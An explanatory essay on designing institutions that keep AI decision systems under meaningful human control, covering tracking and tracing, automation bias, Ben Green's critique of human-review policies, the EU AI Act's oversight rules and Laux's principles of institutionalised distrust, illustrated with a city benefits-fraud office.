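# How institutions can be designed to keep AI under human control

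## What is meaningful human control, and why look for it in institutions?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people govern what an automated system does. To meet it, a system must both respond to the relevant human reasons and have actions that someone can trace to a person who understands the system and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners feared that governments would promise "human control" and mean very little by it. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the standard to cars, hiring, medicine and public administration.

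Human oversight, as distinct from control, is the work of monitoring, correcting or overriding an AI system. People can do that work without controlling anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcomes, and that organisations should not use that human to deflect blame.

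Suppose a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system scores every claim and flags 1,000 as possible fraud. One official reviews the flagged claims and decides in each case whether to stop the payment. The official has 150 working hours a month for this task, or nine minutes per flagged claim, and never sees the other 9,000 claims. The software company that developed the system is the provider, and the office, which uses it, is the deployer. The city can truthfully say that a human decides every case of suspected fraud, but that does not settle who controls the outcome.

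### In the loop and on the loop

People usually define meaningful human control by the role a person plays in a system's decisions. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied these terms to weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can select targets and fire without any human involvement.

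Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. The C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, shows how limited supervision can be. According to the military writer Peter W. Singer, whom the group's report quotes, a human has half a second to overrule it.

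Civilian policy defines the same terms a little differently. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a handbook page that uses definitions issued by an EU expert group in 2019, describes a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, and calls this "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. It describes a human on the loop as someone who intervenes during the system's design and then monitors its operation.

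In the benefits office, the official is in the loop for 1,000 claims. For the 9,000 that the system lets through, nobody is in the loop, and perhaps nobody is on the loop either. These labels describe a person's position in the process but not what the person can do from that position.

### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, replied the following month with *Killer Robots* (2013), which compared the pledge with a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. In that note, the ministry wrote that it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry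 thought such an attack could be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war.

Article 36 pointed out that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so simply promising human control rules out almost nothing. It therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

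The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, entering the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 and then the ethics of AI more broadly, still without an agreed definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts that the first response to worries about autonomous weapons was to keep a person in or on the loop. People then saw that such a person may achieve little against a system working at a pace and scale beyond human capabilities. The word "meaningful" indicated that control required more than a person's presence, but didn't specify what else was needed.

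Researchers at UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so listeners could no longer tell whether the control was over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. "Human control" is ambiguous in the same way at the benefits office, where it might mean control over one claimant's file, over the score at which the system raises a flag, or over the choice to use such a system at all.

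In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the office, for example, the official may control a single file while the head of the office controls the threshold, and a claimant whose rent depends on the payment may control neither. Their definition is wider than meaningful human control, since people can get what they want without anyone being answerable for it.

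### Tracking and tracing

The first full philosophical account of the idea, by two Delft philosophers, was *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds a person responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees that he should go into the street to help someone, but cannot, fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but fails the second because the reasons are somebody else's. The paper extends both requirements from a single mind to a chain of people and machines, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

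Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Likewise, a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason, or the facts that bear on it, been different. One example of a failure to track is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

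Suppose the fraud system gives a high score to people who change address often. Frequent moves may well go along with fraud in past records. But the office's reason for investigating someone is evidence of deceit, and a woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner has given none. The system would still flag her, so it is tracking house moves rather than deceit. A good overall hit rate would not reveal this, so the office would have to compare the scores of claims that differ in the number of moves but not in anything that bears on honesty.

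The reasons a system tracks may belong to designers, legislators or policymakers rather than to the person nearest to it. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit against the wishes of an impatient passenger can therefore be under meaningful human control. Reasons that people settle long in advance become important with AI agents that act too fast for review. But somebody must decide whose reasons count. Two people who agree on every technical fact about the fraud system can still disagree on whether it is under control, because one thinks it should track the treasurer's reasons and the other thinks it should track the claimants'.

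Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The stock example is a driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but who chose to drink knowing they would drive. Responsibility traces back to that choice. With complex machines, it may trace back to someone other than the operator, such as a designer who gave the operator no way to check whether the system would allow a proper response.

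This condition is hard to meet because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits exactly but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but none of them satisfies the condition alone. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The provider's engineers know how often the system wrongly flags people with irregular earnings, and the official knows who will take the blame for a wrong decision. If neither knows what the other knows, tracing fails, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

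Control in this sense does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control. A city that wanted to frighten poor people out of claiming benefits could also satisfy both conditions.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are hard to apply in engineering, so a team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers derived from them four properties that are more practical. The team used automated driving and AI-based hiring as test cases.

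- The system has an explicit domain in which it ought to operate, and it stays inside. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions that a self-driving system can handle; the team added moral limits to the technical ones. The benefits office might lay down that a flag may open an inquiry but may never stop a payment by itself.
- The people and the AI work with compatible pictures of the task, the situation and one another's limits. In hiring, employer, applicants and software need to mean the same thing by "competence".
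- The people involved have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the system does with the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Looking forward, anyone making a morally weighty choice about the system knows that they will answer for it. Looking back from a harm, an investigator can readily find the human decisions that led to it.

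The property about ability and authority contains a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability includes tools and time as well as skill. A driver whose car has no steering wheel cannot steer, even if the law considers them the driver. A hiring manager may have the final say on every candidate and still only approve the software's recommendations.

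The official in the benefits office has responsibility for 1,000 decisions a month and formal authority over all of them. If a proper check takes half an hour, and the official has time to check only 300 claims, then authority and responsibility exceed ability for the other 700. The office could restore the balance by adding 350 hours of staff time, by raising the threshold until the system flags only 300 claims, or by no longer holding the official responsible for claims there is no time to check. The official can't make any of these changes, because other people set the budget, the threshold and the job description.

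The team regards its four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. It leaves the required degree of each to a close study of each setting.

### From the system to the institution

The main reason to look at institutions is that someone other than the reviewer holds the remedies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, because a decision to stop a system has no effect if the system cannot be stopped. But being able to stop a system does not protect anyone if the person responsible does not know when to stop it,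 has no authority to, fears for their job or learns of the trouble too late.

Each of the four needs raises a question for the benefits office. Does the official see why the system flagged a claim, and how often such flags prove wrong? May the official have the whole system suspended, or only dismiss individual flags? What happens to the official's career if the dismissals cause a savings target to be missed? Are nine minutes enough? Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

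Sterz and colleagues, on whom EDPS relies, offer another list that gives more weight to the reviewer's character. It requires the reviewer to have the means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The two lists agree on information and roughly on authority, but to keep a reviewer honest, Sterz and colleagues rely on the reviewer's intentions, while Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on the reviewer's independence. Independence seems safer to design for, since a city can change who pays and promotes an official more easily than it can inspect the official's motives. But the practical difference is smaller than it seems, because EDPS also tells organisations to allow enough time for review and to make sure that staff need not fear consequences for overriding the system.

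Where these conditions are missing, a signature on a file is little evidence of human control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. It proposes explicit tests of this capacity instead of relying on the claim that a human is in the loop. The power to stop a system can also be fictional. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. If the benefits office switched off its software tomorrow, 10,000 claims would still arrive next month, so its power to stop the software depends on having a plan for handling them.

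This argument is about what control requires, and it leaves open whether any institution can supply it. Proposals for institutions that might do so follow four designs. Divided authority gives the powers to build, check and stop a system to people who do not answer to one another, so the manager with the savings target would not also set the fraud threshold. Context-sensitivity fits the kind and amount of oversight to the setting, on the view that a missile battery and a benefits office need different rules. Relational accountability consists of duties between particular people and groups to explain, listen and put things right, so a claimant who wrongly lost her payments could go to someone who owed her an explanation and a remedy. Deliberation brings members of the public together to learn about a question, discuss it and reach a judgment. It suits the question of whose reasons the system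 should follow, which tracking leaves unanswered. In the benefits office, that question includes how many honest people the city may put under suspicion to catch one cheat.

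## Why is a human reviewer often not enough?

Governments that use algorithms to inform decisions usually promise that a person will review the recommendations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan collected 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals, and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

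### Three ways to require a human

Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Their main model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards.

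Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases with a high impact on people. Ten of the 14 concern American tools that predict risk in criminal justice and child welfare. These ten present the freedom of judges and social workers to disagree with the tools as a safeguard against the tools' mistakes.

The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the machine's answer.

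Green finds the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions the weakest. Most high-stakes public systems already leave the final decision to a person, so the restrictions do not apply to them. Where they do apply, an agency can technically avoid them by adding a person to sign off on decisions. The right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the harm has already been done.

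Under British law, adding a human reviewer can reduce what a person is entitled to. Since February 2026, people in the UK have had four safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells employers that they may either add such involvement, which takes them outside the rules, or apply the safeguards. If the benefits office were British and its nine-minute review counted as meaningful, 1,000 claimants a month would lose all four safeguards, which would be fair only if the review protected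 them better.

Regulators and courts have tried to stop organisations from using a token reviewer in this way. According to EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the ruling means that a loan decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. The paper adds that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human actually made a given decision.

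The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same problem in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that merely having a human in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee's test requires a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than a view simply shaped by the system's output. Crick would also require that the reviewer have authority and time. Information, independence, authority and time are the same four needs that Rosenbacke and colleagues list.

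The committee wants Parliament to strengthen the data protection rules on automated decisions, as part of a larger programme with an AI Bill and a single regulator. These are only recommendations, so the law is still as Huq describes it. The committee also notes that the British public sector already uses AI to detect benefit fraud, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

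The committee's test is hard to pass. An official who sees a claim only because a system marked it as suspicious starts from the system's assessment.

### What people do with a machine's advice

For decades, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, in both experts and laypeople. The bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In the benefits office, a reviewer might pay a fraudulent claim because no flag appeared (omission), or stop an honest claimant's payments because of a flag, despite evidence in the file that cleared her (commission). Training reduces the bias somewhat, but neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the machine's output eliminate it.

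People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. The studies Green reviews suggest that reviewers are poor at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they usually make the result worse when they depart from a recommendation. Both mistakes also occur outside the laboratory. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing before trial, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

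The evidence Green collected also gives little support to policymakers' common hope that a reviewer who understands the system will do better. Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. Reviewers also find it hard to treat the machine's output as one factor among many. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

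Human review often falls short partly because the job itself is difficult. An agency typically buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is good can be harder than making one. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

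Some results are more favourable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and an evaluation found that the staff who screen calls overrode many of its errors. Experiments have found that people use advice better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. Although people choose badly when to depart from an algorithm, its advice can still make their predictions more accurate. A reviewer with an algorithm may therefore do better than the reviewer alone but worse than the algorithm alone. Whether that counts as success depends on why the office wanted a reviewer.

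The benefits office could use preliminary decisions, but it would have to change what its official sees. The official now sees only flagged claims, and so knows the machine's assessment before opening the file. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims and hide which ones were flagged. This would take time, but it would also give the city its first look at the 9,000 claims that nobody reads.

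Green's evidence has limits. It dates from before 2022 and mostly concerns risk scores, classifiers and older automation, not the language models that now draft whole assessments in fluent prose. Many of the experiments used laypeople, who may behave differently from experienced officials. The Allegheny result shows that poor oversight is not inevitable. Still, the findings are consistent enough that anyone who relies on a reviewer as a safeguard should have to show that the safeguard works.

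### Nine minutes per claim

Even if, contrary to this evidence, the official in the benefits office had no automation bias and never made a mistake when checking a claim properly, the workload alone could still make the review ineffective.

The official's 150 hours a month come to 9,000 minutes, and a proper check, as before, takes 30. Say that merely opening a file, reading the summary and recording a decision takes four. If the official checks *x* claims properly and signs off the rest, then

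30*x* + 4(1,000 − *x*) = 9,000

which gives *x* ≈ 192. The other 808 claimants get four minutes each.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. If the official picks claims to check at random, about 115 of the 192 checks will find a wrong flag, and those claimants will keep their payments. The other 485 honest claimants will lose theirs, even though a human reviewed each case. An experienced official might do better by picking the files that look doubtful, but four minutes with a summary gives them little basis for choosing.

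From outside, this would look like active oversight. Regulators' guidance treats constant agreement with a machine as a sign that the decision is really automated, but this official rejects more than 11% of the flags. The city would have to recheck some of the files the official had signed to discover the problem. Rechecking a sample of 50 would take 25 hours and turn up about 30 mistakes.

Rules meant to improve the review can make it worse. Some agencies require staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a practice that Green thinks researchers should test. This adds work only when the official disagrees with the machine. If a written justification takes 20 minutes, a proper check takes 50 minutes when the official dismisses the flag and 30 when they confirm it. With 60% of flags wrong, the average check takes 42 minutes, so the official has time for about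 132 proper checks and corrects 79 mistakes instead of 115.

The office could reverse the rule and ask for written reasons whenever the official stops a payment. Even an official who agreed with every flag would then need 24 minutes per claim and run out of hours after 375 claims. The backlog would be a nuisance, but the people who control the budget and the threshold would learn from it that they had been relying on reviews nobody had time to do.

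### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that once a policy names a human reviewer as a safeguard, officials and the public may stop asking whether the algorithm is good enough to use at all.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of serious doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, provided that they used their discretion and received a written list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The court may have thought the tool too unreliable to use without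 a judge's oversight, but Green argues that it had little evidence that oversight would make the tool reliable.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer is also the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people who chose it.

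Green finds the pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief did too, telling a television programme that facial recognition had not failed and that "a horrible investigation" had. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's own data showed that officers used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders decided to give them the system, and more careful detective work would not have made that a good decision.

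Something similar could happen in the case of the woman who moved three times to escape a violent partner. An inquiry into why she lost her benefits would find the official's name on her file, beside a record of a four-minute review, but not the name of the person who set the threshold or the person who decided that one official was enough.

AI developers can also pass responsibility down the supply chain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, although deployers are often less able to see the risks. A city that takes on a provider's liability in this way can then blame its official. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that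 monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act does more to address the weakness of reviewers than most of the policies in Green's survey. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including some used in education, credit scoring and public services, and would probably apply to the fraud system. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention independence or time, although "support" might cover time.

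As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. They think the legislators gave this duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but fatigue, workload, training and the social environment also cause automation bias, and the deployer controls those. In the benefits office, the software company could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen while the city still allowed nine minutes per claim. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, but that article does not mention the bias.

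The Act also leaves open what "aware" means and which measures are enough, so providers may decide that a notice in the manual is sufficient. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a notice that changes nothing is not effective. Awareness may not be the right target, since a lighter workload makes automation bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. If efforts to counter the bias go too far, overseers may learn to distrust the machine and reject correct results, which harms the people whose cases they review.

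Enforcement would be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer deferred to the machine. Showing a bias normally takes many decisions or an experiment, and it requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises to select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's own measure. The employer's overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage for deciding such cases. A court would probably have to rely on psychologists who examined the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on the decisions, which would be strong evidence in the case of the benefits office.

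Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that accompany the Act should require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most thorough approach, but they expect legislators to find it too expensive to require everywhere. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

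There is still time to write this into the standards, because they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one standard, on how providers manage quality. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, Article 14 does not bind a European city that runs a fraud system like the one in the benefits office.

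### Green's alternative: justify the system before adopting it

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual decision to the earlier decision to adopt a system. He doesn't want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms decide alone, or to ban algorithms altogether. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its plan, which must first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition, because greater accuracy or better review would not fix what is wrong with them. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far to trust the algorithm. Trust depends on rigorous tests for the specific task, on openness about the code, training data and development process, and on the stakes,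 since more serious decisions require stronger proof. Green combines discretion and trust as follows.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, entirely or mostly | Humans decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

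Checking whether a claimant's declared income exceeds a limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether a wrong declaration was deceit or confusion takes a lot. A fraud system in which 600 of 1,000 flags are wrong would probably belong at the top right, where Green would not let the office use it, even with an official reviewing the flags.

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople to find problems and try out remedies, then repeat the tests with practitioners. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could perform the oversight the plan assigned to them. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the benefits office,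 a trial could give officials old claims whose true outcomes the city already knew, allow nine minutes for each, and count how many wrong flags they caught. The trial would cost little compared with the harm of wrongly stopping 485 payments a month.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency can use the system. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must report to the City Council on the proposed uses, effects and governance of any surveillance technology, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

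The proposal addresses both of Green's complaints. Existing policies assume that reviewers can do the job, but the proposal requires the agency to supply evidence that they can. And because the agency's leaders sign the justification, it is harder for them to blame an official later for failing at a task no one had shown to be possible. When Green wrote, none of the policies he had surveyed required public approval or tests of people and algorithms together before use.

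English law may already contain part of the first stage. Huq relies on a 1976 case in which the House of Lords ruled against an education minister who had ordered Tameside council to drop its plan to keep selective grammar schools. The minister acted partly because teachers threatened not to help select the pupils, but he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them. The case established that public authorities must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must therefore inquire into the system's reliability and suitability as well as the facts of the case. The duty is modest, because courts step in only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and only after the decision, once somebody has sued.

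Green's version would take effect before anyone is harmed, but it has weaknesses. A test with last year's software is weaker evidence about this year's, so a city whose provider updates the system often would have to keep testing. Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge, and a council can approve a report as carelessly as an official signs a file. The agency that wants the system also writes the report and plans the experiments. Unless someone outside the agency has the skill and authority to check that work, the council will be in much the same position when it reviews the agency's recommendation as the official is when reviewing the machine's.

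## How can authority be divided so that no one decides alone?

The person who checks an agency's report on its own system may also be careless, unqualified or eager to please. Dividing authority limits the damage one such person can do. Authority can be divided inside the benefits office, between the city and its regulators, and between countries.

### Changing a decision and correcting it

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) classifies overseers by when they can act. First-degree overseers, such as a judge who consults a risk score or a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis, can change a decision before it takes effect. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision afterwards. Facebook has both. Its moderators decide whether to remove posts that software has flagged, and an Oversight Board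 hears appeals. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had taken down.

In the benefits office, the official who reviews the 1,000 flagged claims is a first-degree overseer. A tribunal that hears a claimant's appeal is a second-degree overseer, as is an auditor who rechecks 50 of the official's signed files. Nobody looks at the other 9,000 claims, but whoever set the threshold affected all of them. Similarly, Laux argues that a bank that sets the score at which its software cancels a card payment influences every payment, even if no employee sees any of them. Laux therefore wants AI developers to carry some oversight duties, particularly where a system keeps changing after the sale and the deployer could not oversee it effectively alone.

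Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The official is short of time and may have a savings target to meet. An outside auditor has more time but may want the city to hire them again. If a decision is appealed, an untrained appeal officer may favour the machine's score over the official's judgment. In experiments that Laux cites, people without expertise in forecasting gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

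### Six principles of institutionalised distrust

Laux proposes designing each overseer's role on the assumption that whoever fills it may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a paradox of democracy: people can trust democratic institutions because elections, courts and separated powers are all based on distrust of those in office. Sztompka listed twelve such principles, and Laux condenses them into six for the oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies.

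The principle of justification requires evidence that overseers can do their job. Laux adopts Green's remedy of testing people and the algorithm together, and adds that the tests should cover incentives as well as skill. A trial in the benefits office would have to reproduce the monthly caseload and the savings target, since an official who spots wrong flags without that pressure may miss them under it. The auditor would need a different test, because finding a bias across thousands of files takes statistical training that judging a single file does not. Overseers also protect fairness, which is hard to measure. The city can count wrongly stopped payments, but people must agree on what fairness requires before it can count unfair ones. Laux warns that a written justification can make that question look settled when it isn't.

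Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer serves. Laux intends them for outside auditors, because a provider that chooses its own auditor can reward a lenient one with more work. The city could appoint an auditor for three years and rule out immediate reappointment. But each new auditor must learn the system from the beginning, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

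One reason to give a decision to a group is that some people can be corrupted. The criminologist John Braithwaite observed that a jury of twelve builds this suspicion into the institution. A group can also draw on more knowledge than any one member has. A caseworker, a statistician and someone who has lived on benefits would probably notice different faults in the fraud system. But groups can also follow whoever speaks first, or grow more extreme as they talk, so they need careful rules for discussion and voting. The office could not convene a panel for each of 1,000 claims, but it could convene one to set the threshold, a single decision that affects all 10,000.

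In "limited competence of institutions", "competence" has the legal sense of a body's powers. Here it means that the manager with the savings target should not set the threshold, choose the auditor or hear complaints. Laux is more concerned about the overseers at the top. Others will defer to an oversight body that shows technical skill, and its influence may spread well beyond its remit. Laux would have several bodies with similar expertise check one another, perhaps as competitors, and points to aviation, where Airbus built automation that can override the pilot while Boeing let the pilot override the automation. But if organisations choose their own auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself.

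Under the principle of justiciability and accountability, people affected by a failure of oversight can take it to an appeal body or a court. Laux also raises the possibility of making overseers liable for negligence. A claimant could then challenge the quality of a review as well as its result, for example by showing that it lasted only four minutes. The people who set the overseer's workload would also have to be liable. Otherwise, liability would only strengthen the moral crumple zone, in which the overseer takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

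The claimant can show this only if the office discloses how it reviews claims, which is the purpose of transparency. Laux applies this principle to human oversight as well as to the algorithm. The city would have to publish, in a form that laypeople can follow, how many claims each official reviews, how long they spend on each, what rechecks of signed files find, and whether the reviewers use AI. People trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, so organisations have a motive to exaggerate the human's role.

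Laux expects all the applicable principles to reduce the harm from bad incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent, and rotation may make them less competent. These expectations come from democratic theory, since nobody has tested the six principles together on a working AI system. None of the principles would directly give the official more than nine minutes, though a failed trial or an embarrassing published figure might lead the council to pay for more time.

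### When two people must agree

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars a deployer from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the provision. The rule applies from December 2027, as do the other rules for uses listed in Annex III.

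Remote biometric identification means recognising people from their faces, voices or other bodily features without their active involvement. The European Commission's guidance page *Biometrics* gives the example of a stadium operator comparing camera footage with a database after an incident. The rule does not cover a face scan that checks for banned fans at the stadium gate, because visitors step up to it themselves. It also does not cover unlocking a phone.

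EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. A police force in a country that waived it could act on a facial recognition match that only one officer had checked.

Legislators made the rule because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for a person, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. That reason seems to apply equally to stopping someone's income. The list of high-risk uses in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, and an accompanying recital describes claimants as typically dependent on the benefits and in a vulnerable position. Yet the two-person rule does not cover these systems, so a benefits office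 will be able to stop a family's payments on one official's decision, while a broadcaster that uses face recognition to identify a politician in its archive will need two people to confirm the match before acting on it.

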